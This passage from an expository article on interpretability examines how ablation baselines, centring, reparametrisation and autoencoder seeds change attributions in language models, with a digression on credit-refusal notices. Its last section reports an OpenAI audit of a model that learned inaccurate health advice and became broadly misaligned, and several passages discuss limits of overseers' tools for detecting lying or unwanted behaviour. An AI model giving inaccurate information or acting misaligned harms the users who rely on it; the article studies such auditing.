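To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson choose the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

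a* = the a that minimises the average of L(prediction with the component fixed at a, original prediction)

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than a*, because a random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses for individual constants, which cannot be lower than the loss for the best constant.

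The mean is the best constant when later computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson note that otherwise it can be an arbitrarily poor choice, as it is in the absolute-value example.

They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, where the model completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob with the right name. They also ran a counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its value on a matched prompt containing different, random names. This keeps most of the sentence intact, so they considered it the best of the earlier measures when a suitable matched prompt exists.

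| Ablation | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a component's output with a better constant than zero removed almost nine tenths of the damage for the median component. Using the mean still did three times as much damage as using the best constant. The ranking of components also changed, and most under zero ablation. The last column measures agreement between methods, not accuracy, because nobody knows the true importance of each component. Li and Janson also point out that a counterfactual value still carries some information about the original prompt.

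Newer work shows that the choice of baseline can affect substantive findings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in the same model, which take over a job when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, ranking heads by ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with a baseline of zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which accounts for how heads behave when others are missing, scored at least 0.941 with every baseline, so the choice mattered much less.

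Claims that a few components are enough for a prediction also need a baseline, which sets what the rest of the network outputs. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used zeros. A model with GPT-2 small's architecture still produced the same token when Oskin zeroed all but eight of its neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head) at that position. Keeping eight random ones instead never produced the same token in 115 predictions. This shows what the eight can do when the others output nothing, which may differ from what they do when the others output their averages.

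### Twelve neurons with a constant signal

An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) separates the constant part from the deviation unusually clearly. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The outcome was the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other one.

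For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons from two layers, largely by how much zeroing them reduced the margin. Zeroing all twelve lowered it by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The group passed other common tests as well:

- The effect of zeroing several neurons was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.
- Across all 4,095 non-empty subsets, the ranking of effects hardly changed when Yavuz rephrased the questions.
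- The group also lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

When Yavuz replaced these neurons' values with values from other capital questions, the median change in the margin was between 0 and 1 per cent, whether the replacement came from a single question or was an average over several. This is evidence against the idea that the neurons help the model recall capitals, which a researcher could easily have concluded without this test.

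The neurons' median magnitude was 2.53, but each neuron typically differed from its own average on other questions by only 0.12. This explains the difference, because zeroing the neurons removed a large, nearly constant signal, while mean ablation changed almost nothing in the network. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options, which also suggests it carried nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm.

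However, the result depends on the reference prompts. All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format. The neurons may well carry information that distinguishes these questions from other text, such as the presence of two lettered options. If so, resampling from ordinary web pages could change the margin considerably.

Replacing neurons' values with values from other questions does not always have an effect near zero. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Zeroing the zero-selected neurons in Qwen3-1.7B lowered the median margin by 131 per cent, and giving them values from a different question lowered it by 137 per cent. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model now scores the wrong answer above the right one. The values of these neurons clearly varied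 between questions in ways that mattered to the answer.

The study covers models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, intervenes only at the last position of the prompt, and compares each group with a single random draw of neurons. These limits affect any estimate of how common such groups are, but one clear case is enough to show that zeroing and mean ablation can disagree completely.

### Credit with and without the task

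Attribution methods that do not intervene on the network can give credit to constant signals too. UNPACK, the method of Chen, Plaat and van Stein that starts from vocabulary-centred contributions, works as follows:

1. Give each component its contribution to the logit as credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attended to, and an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each added in the direction of the credited output.
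3. Divide each of those shares among the earlier components that supplied it. For a head, a third goes through each of the queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and the values, which determine what it copies.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the tokens of the prompt.

UNPACK holds attention weights and neuron activations at the values they had on the prompt, so each step divides a sum among its terms. Positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, which would make some shares very large, so UNPACK sets a minimum size for the total it divides by. Without this minimum, its ranking of input tokens was close to chance in a small test.

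Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared a related score, the strength of the connections between components, with the damage caused by ablation. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed a component's output from the input to later attention layers or MLPs. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and the damage was between 0.72 and 0.96.

They then applied UNPACK to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier experiments had identified a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that a name occurs twice, and others suppress the repeated name. UNPACK found the expected connections among heads above layer 0, the network's first layer. When layer 0 was included, however, many of the top-ranked components were in that layer.

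To find out why, the researchers repeated the analysis on control prompts in which no name occurs twice. The table gives the average share of credit that several heads received for their input to the heads that suppress the repeated name.

| Head | Role in the known circuit | Share with a repeated name | Share without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Detects repetition | 4.39% | 0.21% |
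| Layer 5, head 5 | Detects repetition | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Detects repetition | 10.82% | 14.65% |

The first two heads lost more than 90 per cent of their credit when the task was removed. The heads in layer 0 kept theirs and appeared among the sources on every prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that components in layer 0 behave like a bias term. UNPACK leaves out the model's explicit bias parameters, so any constant contribution must come from the components' ordinary outputs.

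The last row calls for some caution because layer 0's head 1 belongs to the known circuit, yet its share of credit did not fall on the control prompts. A steady share shows that a head keeps contributing a similar amount, but the head could still write one vector for a repeated name and another for a new name, and receive similar credit for both. Measuring its deviation directly, or replacing its output with its mean, would better test whether it acts as a bias.

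Some of layer 0's output also varies between prompts. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested how GPT-2 small recalls facts, dividing the model into 24 groups of components. The MLP in layer 0 ranked first whether the researchers replaced its output with zeros, its mean or its output on another prompt. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output and removes the part that varies, so the model must have relied on the varying part.

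Comparing against control prompts also requires a suitable control. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had none for a second task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The components named in an earlier study of that task reached the top four places only after the researchers excluded layer 0. Excluding a whole layer is cruder than centring because it also discards any deviations that matter.

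### When the constant is necessary

In Yavuz's experiment, zeroing the twelve neurons reduced the model's margin by more than a quarter, so the answer depends on their signal, even though that signal is nearly the same for every question. Centring gives the neurons almost no credit for this contribution.

In an additive model, we lose little by moving a constant to the intercept, because no other term depends on it. In a network, the constant may change how later components respond to their other inputs. Suppose a later neuron outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One component always adds 2 to the neuron's input, and another adds −1 or +1 depending on the prompt. The neuron then outputs 1 or 3, a difference of 2. Without the first component, it would output 0 or 1, a difference of 1. The first component's centred output is zero on every prompt, but removing the component halves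 the effect of the other component's signal.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they pruned GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for a single task. At the same tolerance for error, they could remove more of the model if they replaced components' outputs with their means than if they set them to zero. Zeroing also marked as important some components that manual studies had left out of the circuit. Their explanation is that these components support the circuit without belonging to it. For example, when the model completes three-letter acronyms, some earlier heads pass on information about position that the main heads use.

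They describe zeroing as too aggressive, which is fair if the aim is a small circuit that a person can study. The objection is less convincing if an engineer plans to delete the component. The network will then receive zeros unless the engineer also adds the mean as a bias, so a test with mean values would miss the damage.

An overseer should therefore be careful with claims that a model doesn't use a component. If a component's deviation is zero on every possible prompt, its output carries no information about the prompt and a fixed bias could replace it exactly, but the model may still fail if the component is removed without that replacement. A large effect from zeroing a component shows that the model needs something from it, but perhaps only a constant that a bias could supply.

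Yavuz recommends that researchers report a content-matched control, which uses values from other suitable prompts, alongside the usual comparison with random neurons. For the twelve neurons, they would report both the 27 per cent loss when the neurons' signal is removed and the almost zero loss when it is replaced with the signal from a different capital question.

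## Which ambiguities inside a network does centring leave?

Centring every component's output over an agreed set of prompts leaves no constants to move between components. But a network can still be rewritten so that its internal parts vary differently from prompt to prompt while the network's outputs stay the same.

### A change of basis inside an attention head

The value vectors that an attention head averages come from multiplying the vector xₛ at each position by a value matrix V. With attention weights αₛ and output matrix W as before, and leaving out biases, the head writes

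Σₛ αₛ xₛ V W

Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, undoes. Since

(VR)(R⁻¹W) = VW

a head with the matrices VR and R⁻¹W writes the same vector on every prompt. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's output identifies only the product VW, not the two matrices.

Suppose a head has two internal coordinates, and its averaged value vector on some prompt is (3, 1). Let W be the identity matrix, so that the first coordinate goes to the logit of "Paris" and the second to the logit of "Rome". Let R have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The value vector becomes (3, 4), and the new output matrix is R⁻¹.

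| Coordinate | Value | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Original, second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewritten, first | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Rewritten, second | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both versions add 3 to "Paris" and 1 to "Rome". In the original head, the first coordinate contributes nothing to "Rome", but in the rewritten head it contributes a large negative amount.

Centring doesn't remove this ambiguity. If the value vector is (−3, −1) on another, equally common prompt, every contribution in the table already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. Contrasts between prompts don't depend on the choice of zero point, but they still differ between the two versions of the head. Between these two prompts, the second coordinate's contribution to "Rome" changes by 2 in the original head and by 8 in the rewritten one. Ablating a single coordinate also gives different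 results, since replacing the first coordinate with its mean of zero leaves 1 for "Rome" in the original head and 4 in the rewritten one.

An additive model has one free constant per feature, while a head with 64 value dimensions has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free numbers in R. The head's output, its direct logit attribution and the effect of ablating it don't depend on R, so this ambiguity doesn't affect claims about the whole head. But the attention channels in Oskin's small sufficient sets do depend on R, so rewriting the network might change which set is sufficient.

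The query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, also affect its output only through their product. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the two products as the canonical description of a head. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding a token's position restrict the freedom in the query-key product.

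Neurons in an MLP are better defined. The network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, so mixing two neurons would generally change the output. We can still reorder neurons without changing the output. If a neuron outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, we can also double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. This doubles its activation, but the neuron still responds to the same inputs.

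Even a simple rescaling can mislead a measurement that uses the matrices separately. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examined scores based on the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's weights, which engineers use to decide which heads to remove. Dividing one matrix of a pair by c and multiplying the other by c changes nothing in the output. If the squared gradients for the two matrices were a and b, the head's squared score becomes

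ac² + b/c²

This has no upper limit as long as a and b are positive, so we can put the heads in any order by raising their scores one at a time until each exceeds the one before.

Kim pruned two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions. Kim used gradient scores to choose 22 heads to remove from each, and the two sets differed in four heads. After pruning, one version was 95 per cent accurate and the other 51 per cent. That was the largest gap in 14 such tests. The eight published models in the study needed only mild rescaling to balance their paired matrices, but some standard compression methods rescale paired weights before pruning. Balancing the pairs first, or scoring a head by removing it whole, led to the same pruning decisions for both versions in every test. Rescaling the pairs doesn't change gradients with respect to the model's input, so the input attributions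 discussed earlier don't have this problem.

### Learned features and random seeds

If the coordinates are arbitrary, perhaps the activations themselves can suggest better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation vector h as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + zₘeₘ

Each direction eᵢ is a learned feature, and zᵢ, which is usually 0, is its activation. Researchers hope that each learned feature stands for one recognisable concept. Centring helps little here, because subtracting the average of each zᵢ and adding the matching vectors to b does not change the directions.

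Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the directions are unique. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the roughly 32,000 features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it and its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

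With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted its activity well, but the other seed had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

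Agreement between runs depends a good deal on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older design that penalises the total activation than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 per cent of other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. They compared only decoder directions, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

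| Autoencoder | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, about 62 active | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK, 64 active | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The older design is more reproducible but loses more of the original activation.

Gerasimov and colleagues also give the main reply to the pessimistic reading. The unstable features mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared across seeds, but the lower-dimensional space they spanned did. Different seeds seem to produce different axes for the same space, much as changing R does inside a head.

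A simulation shows how this can happen. The researchers built activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed. A feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

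More data would partly settle the matter. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features are reproducible.

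They also prove that the features converge if four conditions hold: the runs share an objective, the sample error approaches the true error, training finds the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. More data can help with the second condition but not the fourth, which is a property of the objective. Estimation and decomposition ambiguity differ in the same way. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens, which suggests that both kinds of ambiguity are present.

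Other methods get a unique answer by making stronger assumptions, and Barez and colleagues describe two in their survey. Independent component analysis provably recovers the underlying features if activations are mixtures of statistically independent sources. Non-negative matrix factorisation has a unique answer if every feature appears in at least one nearly pure example. These assumptions are doubtful for language models, because concepts tend to occur together and activations can be negative.

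### Exact contributions that serve no function

A large contribution may be accidental even when the units are fixed and the arithmetic is exact. A network represents more connections than its residual stream has dimensions, so directions overlap and some connections arise only as side effects of others. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a connection "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

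Their transformer has one layer and no layer normalisation, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions along three paths: directly from the current token and its position, through attention, and through the MLP. In one example, the model has just read the "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE and should predict "E". No path ranks "E" first. Attention favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION", but "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

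The largest direct connection from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Centring over the vocabulary would leave "utions" at the top, because it subtracts the same amount from every token's score.

To separate such connections from useful ones, the researchers measured two things. A connection's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities:

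effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the vector of the connection's contributions to all the logits, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this variance, just as it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. By this measure, "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the most effective connections from "IN". Its contribution was large, but it went to a token that other paths had made very unlikely.

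Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Helpfulness is an average over the training text, and a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

Large contributions can also cancel. One learned feature in this model responds to line breaks, and its strongest positive inputs seemed to come from the token's position in the text. But position affected the feature by two routes, and when one contribution rose the other fell by nearly the same amount, so their sum was a roughly constant bias. Centring each route separately would not reveal the cancellation, because each contribution does vary.

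### Several perfect explanations of one behaviour

An explanation of a network usually identifies a part of it and what that part computes. The tiny network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on. XOR can be built from simpler gates in more than one way, for instance as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

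They followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first starts by finding where the computation happens. They listed every sub-network, deleted everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then went through each of these layer by layer, listing every logic gate that each neuron's activations could represent. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that carry its intermediate results. A match is perfect if changing an intermediate result in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the neurons always produce the same output.

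| What might be unique | What they found in one XOR network |
|---|---|
| The sub-network that does the work | 85 perfect sub-networks |
| The interpretation of a given sub-network | About 536 on average |
| The algorithm that matches the network | Both of the algorithms they tested matched perfectly |
| The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect locations for the two algorithms |

The researchers counted two interpretations as the same if they differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted sub-networks grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. These are toy networks, and a model that has to use its capacity for thousands of tasks might allow fewer alternative interpretations.

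Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that the alternatives remain. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the model for sets of connections that complete sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Using either set alone, with all other connections set to zero, GPT-2 chose the right name every time. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Across 20 such sets, just 11 connections appeared in every set.

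Part of the non-uniqueness, though, comes from using a fairly easy test, which only requires choosing the right name over the wrong one. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of sets overlapped by 6 per cent when sets only had to get the task right, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Yavuz looked for alternatives within a single group of neurons, using the two-step questions mentioned earlier. One asks who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The right answer is "Scar", and the intermediate answer is "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as who the main character is. This usually flipped the model's preference from the right answer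 to the intermediate one, while replacing the values of twelve random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, looking for two that shared no neurons and could each flip the answer alone.

| Model | Questions flipped by the full group | Of these, questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
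| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and a flip only requires their total to exceed the model's original margin. Suppose each of twelve neurons shifts the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons flip the answer, so two disjoint sets are easy to find. If the margin is 8, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of twelve must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found disjoint subsets for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

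The experiment also covers only the twelve preselected neurons, so it could miss alternatives elsewhere. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the logits and did not check that the model wrote the other answer. Values taken from an unrelated question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect is disruption rather than a signal for "Simba".

### Must an explanation be unique?

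Méloux and colleagues set out a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique, and is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They cite a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions for experiments. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the circuits they found as meaningful, provided nobody calls one of them *the* mechanism.

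Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a claim about a network's internals should specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions it covers, and the rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well. This is a reasonable standard, but it is more demanding than it sounds. If an experimenter makes a model refuse requests by changing some activations, the result supports a prediction about that change under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that those activations are the model's refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

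The range of interventions an explanation is tested on matters most. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that were enough for the model to choose the right name 87 per cent of the time with everything else set to zero. In the full model, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when they removed any one of the three, but fell to about 31 per cent when they removed any two. Testing only single removals would therefore make all three wrongly appear unimportant, while running only the three in isolation would make each wrongly appear essential. To meet the pragmatic standard, an explanation must also predict the effects of joint removals, for the replacement values the experimenter will use.

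If two explanations predict different results for an intervention, running it can rule out at least one of them. If they agree on every intervention within the stated range, choosing between them is a convention, like choosing a zero point, and only what they have in common is a finding about the network. Widening the range can make the choice testable. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method that recovers concepts from changes in text. The method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data, but texts in which only one changes would make that possible.

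But some claims need more than a successful prediction. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of a model's features would let people check that it will never lie. That claim covers every route to lying, so finding one route doesn't support it. In the questions where Yavuz found disjoint subsets, blocking one subset would have left another that could flip the answer.

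## Can an overseer rely on centred attributions?

The usual argument for giving an overseer centred attributions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a model should not depend on how someone writes the same model down.
2. For a stated reference distribution, centring gives exactly one description of the model.
3. The centred description therefore tells the overseer what the model relies on.

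The first premise is right for claims about behaviour. If two versions of the lender's model give every applicant the same score, the lender must treat people the same way under both. But the premise is too strong for claims about altering a network's parts, because an engineer who deletes a head or prunes weights works on one particular version. Kim's two sentiment classifiers, for example, behaved identically before Kim pruned them but differently afterwards.

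The second premise holds for an additive model if every combination of feature values can occur. A model with joint effects must also meet the stricter slice condition, and one with several outcomes needs a second round of centring. If the overseer has only data in which features move together, whole curves remain undetermined, and centring never fixes the coordinates inside an attention head. The comparison group also has to be stated, because changing it changed the main reason for the applicant's low score from debt to income.

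Even where both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Setting each effect to zero at a chosen value also gives exactly one description, and in the lender's original coding the applicant's income contributes +1 instead of +0.1. Both numbers come from a unique description, so uniqueness isn't enough to show how much the model relies on her income.

The argument needs a further premise that connects the attribution to what would happen if something changed. Saying that a model relies on a feature normally means that changing the feature would change the output. The applicant's +0.1 instead compares her income effect with an average, so its usefulness depends on what the overseer wants to do.

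### Explaining a refusal

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, under a rule called Regulation B. For refusals based on a scoring system, an official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose those reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor in some group, and select the factors where she fell furthest below. The group can be either

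- applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or
- all applicants.

The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. A major revision of Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 left this wording in place. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the main changes were to other matters, such as liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group.

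The two methods are centring under another name. If mᵢ is the group's average on factor i, the applicant's shortfall is

mᵢ − fᵢ(xᵢ)

which is her centred effect with the sign reversed. Any constant added to the factor cancels, so a lender can't change the reasons by rewriting its scorecard. It can still change them by choosing the other group.

Suppose the lender's passing score is 1. Only applicants with middle income and low debt, or with high income and high debt, score exactly 1. The next possible score is 3, so these applicants make up the whole group at or slightly above the passing score. If a share q of the group has middle income and low debt, our applicant's shortfall is 2(1 − q) on income and 2q on debt.

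| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on debt |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | None (0.1 above average) | 1.0 |
| At the passing score, 70 per cent with middle income and low debt | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| At the passing score, 30 per cent with middle income and low debt | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The principal reason given to the applicant can therefore change because different people happened to score 1 that year. The lender could list both factors, since the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons and only advises that more than four are unlikely to help. But comparing the applicant with all applicants would yield only debt, and in a model with twenty factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the lender lists.

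The notice also need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so a lender may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. The comment doesn't require the lender to name the comparison group either. Either high income or low debt would have brought her to the passing score, which is probably what she most wants to know, but she may reasonably read "debt" as meaning that only her debt stood in the way.

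Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. When a model is additive, Shapley values with marginal averaging over all applicants reproduce the second method exactly. A model with strong interactions has no separate factor scores, so it is unclear what the results should be "substantially similar" to. The comment covers one such case separately, requiring the lender to disclose a factor that leads to automatic denial, such as bankruptcy, regardless of any average.

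### Correcting a wrong sign

To fix a model, an engineer needs to know what an edit will do. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested how well attributions help with this. They used mistakes in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then calculates correctly from there. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a four-by-four matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of a single minus sign.

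The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign. They ranked attention heads by direct logit attribution to this lead, then removed heads one at a time.

| Head | Attribution to the wrong sign's lead | Change in the lead after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 77, head 44 | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a repeat |
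| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 4 (calculus problems) | −0.01 | +0.51 |

The Qwen head ranked first among that model's heads, but removing it changed the average lead of 5.19 logits by only about 3 per cent and flipped none of the 147 wrong signs. Removing all the attention heads in layer 77 together also corrected none. An overseer could have anticipated the small effect from the size of the head's attribution, since 0.36 is small compared with 5.19, but not from the ranking alone.

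The Qwen attribution and ablation also use different baselines. Direct logit attribution compares the head's output with zero, while the researchers' ablation replaced the head's output with its mean. Centring the attribution would remove that mismatch and might bring the two numbers closer.

Centring can't explain the result for Phi, because the researchers set the head's output to zero, so the attribution and the ablation share a baseline. If nothing else had changed, the lead would have fallen by 2.89. The rest of the network must have offset most of that drop, through later layers or normalisation. The Gemma head has the opposite problem. It contributes almost nothing directly, but removing it strengthens the wrong sign because it acts through later MLPs.

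The main source of the wrong signs was a group of late MLP layers. Removing the sign-related part of five such layers in Qwen lowered the lead by 2.52 on the same 147 cases. The researchers sorted these layers into "stamps", which push towards minus whichever sign the model writes, and "amplifiers", which push towards the sign it writes. Centring can make one look like the other. On determinant errors, Qwen's layer 75 is a stamp because it pushes towards minus by an average of 1.74 logits when the model writes minus and by 0.72 when it writes plus. The two groups of errors are almost equal in size, so the average push is about 1.2. Subtracting that average makes the layer look like an amplifier, with a push of about 0.5 towards minus when the model writes minus and about 0.5 towards plus when it writes plus.

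Centring doesn't change the contrast of about 1 logit between the two groups. But the researchers think Qwen makes these errors when nothing counteracts its standing preference for minus, and centring moves that constant preference into a bias. An engineer who reads only the centred attributions would miss the part that most needs correcting. A report that gives centred attributions for a network should therefore show the constants too.

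The researchers then tried to correct the errors by subtracting a "minus" direction from the residual stream at the chosen layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. Across the whole experiment, subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923. But in Llama's determinant problems, the same edit broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs intact. The direction represented "minus" but did not distinguish wrong minus signs from right ones.

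The edit had little effect on Phi. It flipped 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in calculus, although Phi's errors were the most consistently located of any model's, with at least 97 per cent peaking in the last quarter of the network. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and the median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, so removing a few contributions usually left the wrong sign ahead.

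The paper suggests that this kind of edit works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Its own results fit that poorly, because Llama's last layers are amplifiers, yet Llama's calculus errors were the easiest to flip. The evidence is stronger for the paper's more general point that finding where a model writes a decision doesn't show that an edit there will change it.

### Attributions in audits of large models

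AI laboratories have begun to use attributions to investigate unwanted behaviour in their own models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with an acceptable and a misaligned answer to the same prompt, to find the learned features that made the misaligned answer more likely.

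For a learned feature with direction d, their attribution at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation vector at that token, ā is its average over a large distribution of prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along d took its average value. It is a centred attribution with a stated baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also state that the estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between a and ā.

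They rank features by the difference between the attributions for the two answers. One might expect the baseline to cancel here, as it does in a contrast between two inputs. It doesn't, because both answers share a prompt and therefore have the same a. With g′ as the gradient for the acceptable answer, the difference is

δ − δ′ = −((g − g′)·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose that (g − g′)·d is −1, the activation along d is 5, and its average is 4. The feature then scores +1 in favour of the misaligned answer. If the average came from a different set of prompts and was 6, the score would be −1. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report results for only one baseline, so it is unclear how much their ranking depends on that choice.

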